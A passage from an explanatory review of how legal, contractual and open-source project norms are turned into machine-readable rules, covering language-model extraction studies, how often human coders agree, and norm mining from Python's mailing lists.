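A perfect score here covers only the rules that a model wrote. In the complaint clause, all four permissions are labeled correctly, and the missing prohibition does not lower the score. Correctness also depends on the coder's reading. One of the three worked examples in the prompt uses a clause that bans disclosing personal information "except as required to manage a Complaint" with the industry ombudsman. The example turns this exception into an obligation to disclose when the ombudsman asks. That is defensible if "required" means that the ombudsman can demand the information, but another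 coder might have written a permission.

Smaller models on other texts have done worse. In *PolicyKG* (2026), Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly labelled 86.9% of 443 rules from institutional policies. Of those rules, 308 were obligations, so a program that always answered "obligation" would have scored about 70%. Mistral's main weakness was permissions. It labelled 22 of the 75 as obligations, which would lead an agent to treat optional actions as required. On a sample of 50 rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored 88% and Mistral scored 84%, but the sample is too small for that gap to mean much.

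A much simpler method beat Mistral on the full set. In *PolicyKG*, a logistic regression, which is a basic statistical classifier, scored 90.3% using word counts and six features for words that signal modality. Unlike a prompted model, it needed labelled rules to learn from, but an organisation that has a few hundred of these may not need a language model for this step. *EURO-5K* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding reporting duties in EU law, describes a similar result from case law, where small fine-tuned models did about as well as generative ones at extracting the formulas that EU judges use to interpret law. The smaller models' output was also more stable and easier to reproduce.

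It isn't clear how much of the gap between 87% and 100% comes from model size. The Code is a single document in which suppliers' duties follow a regular "must" pattern, and the prompt was tailored to it.

### Contract clauses in 2024

Haque and Singh had tried GPT-3.5 Turbo on contracts a year earlier. They took clauses from CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts in which lawyers and law students had marked the important passages. They chose clauses on termination, changes of control and rights of first refusal, which had been hard for earlier models to identify. They sampled 100 at random, then searched for words such as "unless" and "upon" to find 50 more with complicated logic.

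Their analysis is qualitative. They conclude that ChatGPT did well in many cases but give no accuracy rate, so the study can't show whether later models have improved. Its lasting value is in the list of errors:

- **Wrong type.** One clause said that a party "may" terminate an agreement after a change in control. ChatGPT extracted this permission and added a commitment to terminate. An agent that honoured the commitment would end the agreement whenever the other company changed hands.
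- **Missing details.** Another agreement ran until 18 March 2021 unless a party gave 30 days' written notice. ChatGPT extracted three norms from the clause, and none of them contained the date or the 30 days.
- **Misread conjunctions.** MusclePharm could transfer a contract without the other side's consent if the buyer had similar financial resources and accepted the contract's obligations in writing. ChatGPT treated the buyer's finances as the condition and its written acceptance as the result.
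- **Invented facts.** ChatGPT expanded the abbreviation "VS" to "Vendor Services", when the company was called VirtualScopics.
- **Empty elements.** It often left out the subject or object of a norm. Sometimes this was right, for instance when a clause applied to everybody.

ChatGPT also reversed an exception in the VirtualScopics clause, which is a worse mistake than inventing the name. The clause forbade VirtualScopics to refer an opportunity to another provider unless a company called PPD declined it or didn't offer the service. ChatGPT made PPD's refusal the condition that triggers the ban, which would bar VirtualScopics from going elsewhere when the contract allows it. Haque and Singh discuss the invented name and the two types ChatGPT gave the norm, but they don't mention the reversal, so an expert reader can evidently miss a reversed exception when all the right words are present.

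In two of the paper's examples, "authorization" is also accepted as the label for a right to terminate, although such a right is a power under the paper's own definition. Termination was one of the main clause types, so an accuracy rate would have depended heavily on whether the grader counted that label as correct.

Early prompts didn't specify the direction of each norm type, and ChatGPT often named the right parties but in the wrong roles. Definitions that spelled out who commits to whom, and who forbids whom, reduced these errors.

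### Policies turned into tests

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from four documents about AI and data. Its system, Policy→Tests, splits a document into paragraphs and can filter out those that are unlikely to contain a duty. A language model then writes each rule as a record with separate fields, such as actor, conditions, exceptions and requirement. A second model call checks the record, and a third repairs it if necessary. Later stages can look for logical contradictions, merge duplicates and check whether compliance can be tested.

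The team compared the output with rules written by human annotators. *Coverage* in the table is the share of the annotators' passages for which the system produced at least one rule. *Field similarity* measures how closely the contents of the fields agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Coverage | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.24 |
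| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

According to the abstract, the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines" at the level of both passages and rules. The claim is reasonable for passages, where the F-measure was between 0.75 and 0.84, but hard to reconcile with field similarities of 0.24 to 0.30. Missed passages may have lowered those averages by counting as zero. Dividing by coverage corrects for this but raises them only to about 0.34 to 0.44. The scores don't show that the rules are right, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is wrong, because a language model scored most of the fields and two people can word the same requirement differently.

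Scores for individual fields come from a separate experiment with named models. With GPT-5-mini, similarity was 0.54 for requirements, 0.44 for conditions and 0.91 for exceptions. Although exceptions are supposed to be difficult, their score may be high only because most rules have none, and the model and the annotator both leave the field blank.

The experiment also shows how an average can hide a serious error. When the team added the checking and repair steps to GPT-4o-mini, overall field similarity to the annotators' version rose from 0.25 to 0.29, but similarity for requirements fell from 0.40 to 0.27. The requirement field states what the actor has to do, which is the most important part of a rule. Coverage also fell, from 0.89 to 0.80, although Datla and colleagues write that the steps improved coverage for both models.

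Merging duplicate rules risks combining distinct ones. The system extracted two duties from one part of the AI Act. One was to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and the other was to record, in the provider's processing records, why sensitive data was necessary. The system then merged them, which Datla and colleagues present as a success because they regard the two as one obligation. But a provider could carry out the check properly and still leave the reasons out of its processing records. With GPT-5-mini, merging lowered coverage from 0.94 to 0.89.

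The testability column reflects the law as much as the extractor. A language model marked a rule as testable if there was an objective way to decide whether someone had complied, such as inspecting logs or a system's output. It marked 66 of the 77 HIPAA rules as testable but only 17 of the 51 from the AI Act. Of the HIPAA rules, 31 could be tested from an AI system's inputs and outputs alone, and the team later built three of these into an agent's guardrails. None of the 17 AI Act rules could be tested this way. Even if these articles of the AI Act were extracted perfectly, a program couldn't check many of the duties by watching what an agent writes.

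Datla and colleagues report that the system still drops or softens qualifiers, assigns duties to the wrong party when the relevant words are in another clause, and has trouble with exceptions inside exceptions. It can also confuse "may", "should" and "shall". The check for contradictions doesn't catch most of these errors, because a rule set can be consistent and still lack a prohibition.

Which law is hardest to extract rules from depends partly on the extractor. Policy→Tests had its lowest coverage on the AI Act. *EURO-5K* mentions a 2025 project that used a language model to extract obligations from EU laws, which did well on the AI Act but had trouble with the data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act.

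### Language models as judges

Making a gold standard is expensive, and Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *De Jure*, did not use one. Their system, built at the investment company Vanguard, extracts rules section by section. A separate model from Cohere then scores the output on 19 criteria: six for metadata such as titles and dates, five for definitions and eight for the rules themselves. If the average for any of these groups falls below 90%, the extracting model tries again using the scoring model's criticisms, up to three times, and the system keeps the version with the highest score.

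On the US law that regulates investment advisers, the final scores out of 5 were 4.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 4.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.85 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored 4.76 on HIPAA and 4.71 on the EU AI Act.

These scores do not measure accuracy, because the same judge chose which version to keep and gave the final score. A mistake that the judge overlooks therefore survives selection and does not lower the score. The overall score is also an average of the three groups, so metadata counts for a third of it. On the rules alone, the scores for the investment law ranged from 4.53 to 4.75.

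Guliani and colleagues argue that the judge can tell good extractions from poor ones. It gave lower scores on the laws they had expected to be harder, and in one example it scored a poor extraction at 0.55 out of 1, then passed the repaired version at 0.90. This is evidence that the judge detects some defects, but a human would have to check a sample to find out how many it misses. The judge also found no invented content in any model's output. The paper concludes from this that the method eliminates fabrication, which is a strong conclusion to base on one model's assessment of other models.

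The 90% threshold can also let through a rule whose type is wrong. Guliani and colleagues warn that mistaking an obligation for a permission silently inverts what compliance means. Suppose a section contains one rule, and the judge gives it 1 out of 5 for its type and full marks on the other seven criteria. It scores 36 out of 40, exactly 90%, so the system doesn't send it back.

De Jure also compares its rules with those of Datla and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each one twice, once with rules retrieved from each system. A judge model then picked the better answer. It preferred the answers based on De Jure's rules about 74% of the time when Claude received one rule and 84% of the time when Claude received ten.

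A model judged the De Jure records more useful for answering questions, but this may have little to do with extraction. Each De Jure record quotes the law, while a Policy→Tests record only cites it. If Claude saw the quoted text, it could have answered from that and ignored the extracted conditions. Testing the records without the quoted text would show whether this explains the difference.

### Checking the decision

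A more direct way to test extracted rules is to apply them to the facts of a case and check whether they produce the right decision. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 such tasks on US federal taxes, immigration, state housing law and airline baggage policies. A model can either answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and have a solver compute the answer.

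Even the best scores by frontier and coding models in April 2026 were low on the hard tasks. The top score was 44.4% on numerical tax questions. On housing law, the top macro-F1, which averages the F-measure over the possible answers, was 46.6 out of 100. A wrong answer in this benchmark may come from misreading the facts as easily as from a bad rule, so the scores don't measure extraction alone. They are still the closest thing to a measure of what happens when somebody relies on a model's reading of a statute. The extraction studies published in 2026 mostly used older or smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and Mistral 7B. Stronger models would probably extract rules more accurately, but these studies don't show by how much.

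Even a test of decisions can mislead if it reports only an average. For example, a test of the complaint clause might have five cases. In four, the supplier has consent or has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). In the fifth, none of these is true, so the clause should stop the supplier from closing the complaint. The incomplete set of four permissions scores 80% because it fails only the fifth case. A useful report would count wrongful closures separately from wrongful refusals, since a consumer loses much more from a wrongful closure.

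### What extraction costs

Running the models costs very little. Datla and colleagues spent $3.50 on the AI Act articles and $20 on all four documents, with run times of roughly half an hour to three hours each. They estimate that an experienced annotator needs 5 to 8 minutes per rule, which comes to 32 to 51 hours for the 385 rules in the four documents, not counting time to resolve disagreements. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on US federal rulemaking, used GPT-5-mini to extract obligations, permissions and exceptions from proposed and final rules. The whole project, including tests of eight models, cost about $340 in model fees.

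Neither figure includes the time people need to check the results. Datla and colleagues accept that human oversight remains essential when the stakes are high. They cite a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center on experiments in translating the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, into machine-readable form. A coder who starts from a model's draft would still have to run the scenario tests that Cristani and colleagues recommend.

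Reading the 385 rules at two minutes each would take about 13 hours, which still saves a lot of time. But a reviewer would have to read the law again to find the rules the model missed. Coverage on the AI Act was 0.55, so the system produced nothing for nearly half of the passages in which annotators had found a rule.

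## Do human experts extract the same rules from the same law?

Researchers grade language models against rules that human experts wrote, but experts who work separately rarely write the same rules. In an Australian experiment, three legally trained coders encoded the same sections of a statute and produced no matching rules. Much of the mismatch was in notation, but some of the differences would change what an agent does.

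### The Copyright Act experiment

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment described in *Encoding legislation* over two weeks in late 2020. The coders were research assistants who had already worked together on a project to turn Australian legislation into code. They wrote their rules in Turnip, a programming language based on Defeasible Deontic Logic, and had up to 7.5 hours each week.

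In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions in the Copyright Act 1968. These allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright includes, which works have it and what infringes it.

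Witt and colleagues compared the coders in pairs. They divided the number of items two coders had in common by the average number the two had written. A program matched the items by comparing text, so even a different capital letter could make two atoms count as different. The team then cleaned the files by hand to standardise capitals and tenses, remove words like "the", and repair rules that wouldn't run. Then they ran the comparison again.

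| Average agreement between pairs | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, week 1 (no shared list) | 4.27% | 39.62% |
| Atoms, week 2 (shared list) | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules, week 1 (no shared list) | 0% | 16.85% |
| Rules, week 2 (shared list) | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The 1.01% agreement in week 2 before cleaning came from one pair of coders who shared about one rule. After cleaning, agreement on rules in week 2 ranged from 26.87% to 53.49%. The two coders who agreed most had each written 43 rules and shared 23, so each had 20 rules that the other lacked.

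The tables in *Encoding legislation* show that 4.27% and 57.64% are similarity scores for atoms, although its introduction describes them as the similarity of the coders' rules. The figure of roughly 10% to 30% for agreement on rules is from week 1, when the coders had no shared list, and was measured after cleaning. The cleaned scores don't measure agreement in meaning, because the cleaning mostly dealt with syntax.

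The shared list probably explains much of the rise in agreement on atoms, since the coders were taking names from the same file. But the experiment can't show how much, because there were only three coders and they encoded different sections each week. The sections in week 2 may have been easier to encode alike.

Coders agree on rules less often than on atoms because every part of a rule has to match. If two coders have an 85% chance of choosing the same atom each time, and a rule needs four atoms, they would choose the same four only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴), even if they always arranged them the same way.

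### When the difference is only notation

Two encodings differ only in notation if they always yield the same conclusions from the same facts. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". An agent would behave the same way under both, but a program that compares their text would find no match.

Differences in vocabulary can be equally harmless. For the research exception, one coder used a single atom, purposeOf.researchOrStudy, while another used at least eight narrower ones, including work.producedBy.personLecturing.inCourseOfStudy. Witt and colleagues generally prefer narrow atoms because a team can combine them later. They suggest reconciling the two versions with a constitutive rule under which any of the eight narrow atoms implies the broad one.

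That repair seems to change the law. The exception depends on why someone uses a work, but several of the narrow atoms describe who produced the work. Under the proposed rule, a publisher who copied a lecturer's notes to sell them would have "the purpose of research or study", because a lecturer produced the notes. The publisher's use would still have to be fair, but it would pass a test it should fail. Witt and colleagues themselves warn that adjusting a rule's structure to fit the programming language can accidentally change the rule's meaning.

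### When the difference changes the outcome

Encoding style can matter more than it appears to. Section 31(1)(c) gives copyright owners control over the commercial rental of certain works reproduced in sound recordings, but not computer programs. Two coders handled the exclusion differently. Simplified and put into the notation used for the complaint clause, their rules were:

```
Coder 1
a1: work(W), -computerProgram(W) ⇒ rentalRight(W)

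Coder 2
b1: work(W)            ⇒ rentalRight(W)
b2: computerProgram(W) ⇒ -rentalRight(W)
b2 > b1
```

Witt and colleagues call both approaches technically sound and the first more straightforward. But suppose W is a song and nobody has recorded whether it is a computer program. Coder 1's version, like the complaint rule that required proof of no consent, can't establish the rental right until someone proves that the song is not a program, while Coder 2's version doesn't require that proof. An agent that used Coder 1's version and treated unproven rights as nonexistent would rent out the recording without asking the owner.

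The coders also disagreed about modality. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research is fair. Two coders made considering them an obligation. The third wrote them as plain facts, so a program using that version could not report a breach of a duty to consider them. In the rules Witt and colleagues print, only one coder includes how much of the work someone copied, although the others may have put this in separate rules.

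Other provisions leave room for disagreement because of their syntax. One part of section 31 covers adaptations of "the first-mentioned work", and the coder has to look back through the section to find that this means the original literary, dramatic or musical work. A coder who took it to mean the adaptation could deprive a novelist of control over performances of a play based on her novel.

References cause trouble too, because part of a rule may be somewhere else:

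- **Within the Act.** Section 10 contains definitions that affect most of the other sections. A coder who gives a word its everyday meaning may end up with a different rule from one who looks it up.
- **In other statutes.** Section 43, on copying for judicial proceedings or professional advice, has links to the Patents Act and the Trade Marks Act.
- **In court decisions.** In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, a court considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study". Witt and colleagues therefore think that separate atoms follow the law better than researchOrStudy does. Since either purpose is enough, the combined atom should give the same result if whoever enters the facts applies both tests. But nothing in its name tells them to.

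The coders in the experiment encoded only the statute. The research team consulted court decisions afterwards.

### Speeding tickets and bankruptcy advice

Programmers can write different programs from the same rule, even when the rule is just a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with a speed limit in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper listed under that title in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement and used a sensor to record the speed of a real car.

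The number of offences depended on how the programmers counted them, which the speed limit doesn't specify. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the programmers had to decide whether every reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of readings was one. They also had to consider whether speeding for longer should make an offence more serious. A police officer with a speed gun doesn't collect a continuous stream of readings, so the question hardly arises on the roadside.

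Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver exceeds the speed limit three times, for 40 seconds each time. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit issues 120 tickets, while one that issues a ticket for each period of speeding issues three. Both programs use the same speed limit and the same readings, so the driver's penalty depends on how the program counts violations.

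In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a website that would tell people whether the excerpt applied to their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including some educational debts and debts for fraud and child support. Courts agree that each debt needs separate consideration.

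Only two of the 15 tools got this right, one from each type of team. Some teams thought people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school, because the exception for student debt appeared in the same list. Others decided that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy.

Adding a law student did not prevent these mistakes, even though several of the law students explained the law correctly. Most wrote an outline or flowchart for their partner to program, and these left gaps. One flowchart stopped as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so the user would never learn that bankruptcy might cancel her student loan. In the successful mixed team, the law student instead learned how the code worked, discussed the cases with the programmer, and wrote the final instructions as if-then statements.

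The teams also diverged over an exception for student debt that would cause "undue hardship". US appeals courts use two tests for this, a stricter one in most of the country and a more lenient one in the First and Eighth Circuits. The 15 tools treated the phrase in five ways:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer science teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all educational debt as impossible to cancel | 1 | 0 |
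| Leave the user to decide what it means | 6 | 0 |
| Borrow a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Make the courts' tests stricter and easier to program | 0 | 5 |
| Send the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Many of the law students replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, a figure that a program can check. But courts have cancelled the loans of people who lived above that line, so a program that used it would wrongly deny relief to some debtors.

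The participants were students who had at most five hours for the task, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded commercial software. Still, it is worrying that 15 of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases, when none of the six law students would.

### Can training make coders agree?

The preprint *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested a stricter procedure on the Copyright Act. Eight law students in Dhaka formed two groups of four and learned to build atoms from fixed patterns, such as subject, predicate and object. "Copyright subsists in the work" became Copyright_Subsist_Work. The groups encoded three sections while the researchers monitored them, then five more independently.

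| Agreement on rules between the groups | Matching the text | Matching the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| With monitoring | 86.7% | about 97% |
| Independently | 18.05% | 37.5% |

The independent results are the better guide to what coders would do by themselves. With monitoring, both groups had help from the same researchers, who may have steered them towards the same answers. The students coded the independent sections second, when they had more practice, but agreement still fell sharply. Those sections were different, and harder text may explain some of the fall. But even after the researchers matched rules by meaning, more than 60% had no counterpart in the other group.

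The preprint reports a large improvement over Witt and colleagues' experiment, but the scores it compares measure different things. Witt and colleagues' scores ignore differences in capitals and tenses, while the preprint's scores reflect whether two rules mean the same thing. The preprint also compares individuals with groups of four, whose members could settle some of their differences before anyone measured them.

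Cristani and colleagues used a different measure and reached a more optimistic conclusion, that legal coding is reliable. They trained 30 people, kept the 14 who performed well enough on trial tasks, and had each of them encode seven texts from Italian law. They then tested the rules on scenarios and found errors in about 6% of them on average.

This doesn't contradict the low agreement on rules, because different rules can decide most cases the same way. But the participants corrected one another's rules before the tests, and the same group encoded both the laws and the scenarios. Cristani and colleagues expect the error rate would rise if different people encoded the laws and the scenarios. They don't report how often two coders wrote equivalent rules.

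The error rate can miss disagreement about how the law applies to a case, as one of Cristani and colleagues' own examples shows. In it, Alberto mistreats his brother Mario for years, and Mario finally kills him with arsenic. Italian law prescribes life imprisonment for homicide by poison or with premeditation, and the printed encoding reaches that result. But one participant argued that the years of abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that applies to any crime, and thought it would probably offset the use of poison but not the premeditation. Cristani and colleagues report that the participants reached contradictory conclusions about the case. By contrast, everyone agreed that a customer who bought a set of knives after testing them had made a contract of sale.

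### What a gold standard can mean

A team of coders has no authority to say what a statute means, so its encoding can't serve as a gold standard of correct answers. In Australia, only the courts can settle a statute's meaning, and they can't approve an encoding in advance because the constitution lets them hear a matter only if there is an immediate right, duty or liability to decide. Witt and colleagues therefore regard any encoding as one interpretation of the law, and they list the lack of a gold standard as a limitation of their study.

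A court's reading can also change, because a higher court may overturn it or a case with slightly different facts may lead to a new interpretation. Two readings can also be authoritative at the same time. The right test for undue hardship, for example, depends on where the debtor's case is heard. A gold standard for that rule would need to specify a place and a date.

A model's score against a gold standard therefore measures agreement with the experts who wrote that standard. Horner and colleagues' best models matched 69% of the experts' rules, but this figure isn't the share of the law they captured. For the other 31%, the models may have made serious errors in some cases and chosen different but defensible readings in others.

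A human baseline would make such scores easier to interpret. Researchers could ask a second expert team to encode the same text and score its rules against the first team's. If the second team also matched 69%, the model would be about as close to the first team as other experts are, but if it matched 95%, the model would be well short of them. The 38.72% from the Copyright Act can't serve as this baseline for the telecommunications code because it comes from a different law and a different matching method.

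Witt and colleagues recommend building scenario tests from decided cases, which offer a firmer standard than rules. Harmless differences in notation don't affect the results of such tests, and the expected answers come from people with the authority to decide. But the tests cover only disputes that reached a court, and few consumers would sue over the closure of a complaint. For ordinary cases, a test set could record more than one acceptable answer where experts disagree, so that a model would lose marks only for an indefensible reading.

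### Reducing disagreement

The easiest remedy is a shared vocabulary. Witt and colleagues propose banks of standard atoms for concepts that appear throughout Australian law, though they note that a term can have several meanings even within one Act. Escher and colleagues give the example of "child", which has several dozen definitions in the US Code. Agreeing on a vocabulary also doesn't show that its terms are right. If all three copyright coders had adopted researchOrStudy, they would have agreed more, but they would also have been more likely to overlook the distinction the court drew.

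Legal review addresses that problem more directly. In the procedure that Witt and colleagues call *legal alignment*, a coder reads the provision, then the rest of the Act, then considers parliament's purpose in passing it. If the meaning is still unclear, the coder consults the courts' general principles of interpretation before returning to the text and writing the rules. Tests based on the statute and court decisions come last, though Witt and colleagues advise starting them as early as possible. They did only preliminary testing.

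The reviewer needs to examine both the plan and the finished program. In half of the mixed teams that Escher and colleagues studied, the law student took no part in testing. One law student approved a tool after the programmer found an error, tried slightly different inputs, and said the tool worked.

Coders can also publish the choices they made. The copyright coders put an asterisk in an atom's description when applying it would require human judgement, and sometimes added a note to check the case law. Burdon et al. (2024) distinguish computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpretation, and argue that setting them out makes coders' choices easier to see. If the speed-limit coders published one sentence saying whether consecutive readings count as one offence, a driver could understand the number of tickets and dispute it. Publishing these choices lets an agent's owner find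 out which reading the agent is using, although two encodings may still disagree.

Governments could go further and publish official encodings, which is one aim of Rules as Code. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper quoted by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, defines Rules as Code as drafting rules in languages that computers can read and use. Some proponents want officials to write the legal text and the code together. The people drafting a speeding law would then have to decide how to count offences before anyone received a ticket, instead of leaving 52 programmers to decide separately.

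An official encoding would make agents more consistent, but it could also spread one mistake to all of them. Australia's "robodebt" system, which the government used to recover welfare overpayments, contained legal errors that produced hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Australian courts would also still have the final say on what the law means, because judges would have to interpret the code even if parliament enacted it as law.

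## How are norms mined from a software repository?

Mining norms from a software repository means inferring a project's rules from the documents, discussions and code that its contributors leave behind. Statutes have an official text, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, write down only some of their rules. Newcomers learn the rest by seeing what happens to other people's work, and a program has to infer these unwritten rules from the project's records.

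Researchers use the word "repository" broadly. In their section of Singh and colleagues' chapter *The Uses of Norms*, Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and Hoa Khanh Dam apply it to archived emails, bug databases and the logs of running software as well as code. Warrick, Casari and colleagues note in *The OCEAN mailing list data set* (2022) that people mostly discuss open-source projects outside the code repository, so a narrower definition would exclude most of the evidence.

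### From written rules to unwritten habits

The table runs roughly from the most explicit evidence to the least.

| Source | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution guide | Duties of people who submit work | Bugzilla's guidelines ask for one bug per report |
| Governance file | Who may change the rules, and how | Python has a document on how the community decides proposals |
| Style configuration | Limits on code that a program can check | No line may exceed 80 characters |
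| Mailing list | Proposed rules, votes and objections | Python developers agree to keep security flaws private until they announce a fix |
| Code review | What a reviewer expects of one change | A Microsoft reviewer objects to the names "res" and "str" |
| Bug report | How users expect the software to behave | A user expects a program to replace outdated copies of files |
| Commit message | Whether contributors explain their changes | Nearly every change comes with a comment |
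| Source code | Habits that nobody may ever have stated | Similar variables have similar names |

In the sources at the top of the table, people have stated the rules, so a program can use the same methods as for statutes and contracts. These sources include context files such as AGENTS.md, which give instructions to coding agents. A style configuration needs no extraction because a machine can already run it. Checkstyle, a program that checks Java code, can flag any line over 80 characters and any method with more than seven inputs. Contributors don't always follow such rules. Terragni (2026) found widespread style violations in 1,036 popular Java projects.

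To mine norms from code reviews and commit messages, a program has to generalise from single cases. A reviewer who asks for a clearer name may be applying a team rule or her own taste, and the program can't tell which from one comment. It does have plenty of comments to compare. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) reports feedback about conventions in roughly a third of the code reviews examined, and suggestions about naming in almost a quarter. Commit messages, the notes that contributors attach to their changes, are weaker evidence, because a program can't tell from them whether contributors have to explain their changes, even if nearly everyone does.

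The records also have gaps. Warrick and colleagues found that the projects they studied had relied less and less on mailing lists over roughly the previous decade, so a program that reads only email will miss newer rules. Public archives almost never include messages that moderators blocked, which would be some of the best evidence of what a community forbids.

### Working back from a reprimand

Savarimuthu and Dam (2014), in *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, proposed an architecture for extracting norms from these records, and their section of *The Uses of Norms* explains the approach. They define a norm as a convention that a community enforces, so they look first for sanctions, as the Candidate Norm Inference algorithm does with agents in a park. In a software project, a sanction might be an angry email, a ticket or a bug report.

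Suppose developer A emails developer B to complain that B uploaded a new version of a file without a valid comment. A program could get from this email to a norm in six steps:

1. **Recognise the sanction.** The program has to identify A's email as a reprimand. People often reprimand one another without using phrases like "must not", so Savarimuthu and Dam suggest searching for synonyms with WordNet.
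2. **Link the records.** It connects the email to the entry for B's file in the project's log.
3. **Check the accusation.** It looks in the log to see whether B's comment really was missing or inadequate.
4. **Infer the rule.** For a prohibition, it looks for acts that came before the sanction. For an obligation, as here, it looks for an act that should have happened and didn't.
5. **Look for support.** It checks whether other contributors endorsed A's complaint or objected to it.
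6. **Ask the project.** The administrators verify the norm before the project publishes it to members.

Savarimuthu and Dam also want the program to follow each norm over time, since a community may stop caring about it.

The second step is hard because the same person may use different names on a mailing list and in the code repository. Warrick and colleagues could find only about a third of the contributors to CPython, the main implementation of Python, in their mailing-list data. Some of the others may never have posted, but the program can't check A's complaint if it can't match the person named in it to an account.

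The fourth step is also difficult for obligations. B failed to do many things before A complained, and the program needs a record of normal practice to work out which omission prompted the complaint. Savarimuthu and Dam single out the first step as a "huge challenge". Even a program that recognised every reprimand would miss any norm that everybody obeys, because nobody gets reprimanded for breaking it.

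### The life of a norm in the Python project

A sanction comes late in the history of a norm. Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms*, describe four phases:

- **Formation.** Members discuss what the convention should be, or it develops through practice.
- **Codification.** Someone may write it down, although many conventions stay in people's heads.
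- **Monitoring.** A program such as Checkstyle looks for violations, or contributors report them.
- **Enforcement.** The project rejects the work, someone issues a ticket or sends an email, or the offender quietly loses the others' trust. Arguments about enforcement can reopen the question of what the convention should be.

In norm mining, the phase in which a message was sent determines what it is evidence of. An email from the formation phase may contain a clear "must" and still be only a proposal. Extracting it as a rule would be a mistake, like extracting a duty from an unsigned contract.

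Dam and colleagues illustrated the cycle with the developers of Python, who propose and debate rules on public mailing lists. Core members have more privileges than others when submitting code. They send their proposals to the wider group for discussion, and Dam and colleagues found that these proposals tended to be accepted. A proposal from anyone else goes to a vote. A core member announces the result, and the community can then monitor and enforce the new rule.

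The team studied emails from the early 2000s by hand and those from 2011 to 2013 with a partly automated tool. They printed five of the norms from the later period:

| Norm | How the discussion ended | Enforcement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers may submit small fixes without code review | Agreement | Optional | Permission |
| Security problems should stay out of public channels until an official channel announces a fix | Agreement | Mandatory | Prohibition |
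| People who join the mentoring programme must register and get an administrator's approval | Agreement | Mandatory | Obligation |
| Documenting public interfaces is encouraged but not mandatory | Vote | Optional | Permission |
| The interface code should be frozen after the release of Python 3.2 | Declaration | Mandatory | Obligation |

Some project rules, such as the fourth norm, fit the usual types poorly. Dam and colleagues list it as a permission in their table but as an obligation in their text. "Encouraged but not mandatory" is neither, because it goes further than allowing an action but stops short of requiring it.

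The tool extracted 3,751 norms from 31,574 emails, or more than three norms for each day of the period. Dam and colleagues don't report how many of these were correct. The Python community is unlikely to have adopted rules at that rate, so the total probably includes repeats, proposals and one-off decisions. The freeze after Python 3.2 is close to a one-off decision, since it concerns a single release.

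### Who can change the rules?

A program that finds a proposal and the whole debate about it must also identify who had the authority to decide. Python's developers record major proposals in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). Until July 2018, the project's founder, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on them as "Benevolent Dictator For Life".

*Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development* (Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger, 2021) draws on about 1.55 million Python emails, of which 91,311 relate to 466 Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). Van Rossum decided 415 of the PEPs, and his delegates decided the other 51. The delegates were usually senior members, such as core developers and the editors who oversee the quality of PEPs. Ordinary contributors wrote about as many PEPs as core developers but almost never decided one.

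A program that ignored this would sometimes get the outcome wrong. *Extracting Rationale for Open Source Software Development Decisions* (2021) gives two examples. Van Rossum accepted PEP 289 because of favourable feedback, but he accepted PEP 285 "despite the negative feedback", so counting supportive emails would have predicted only the first decision. Reasons can also be hard to find. Sharma and colleagues found an explicit reason for only 193 of the 248 PEPs that had been accepted or rejected.

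People don't always follow the governance file that should settle who makes a project's decisions. Savarimuthu, Dam and colleagues (2016) found in *Process compliance in open source software development* that the Python community's decision-making departed from its documented process. The decision-maker can also change. Van Rossum, who had the final say in Python, resigned on 12 July 2018, and the community later elected a steering council. An agent that had learned from the earlier emails would still defer to him.

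### Breaking governance text into parts

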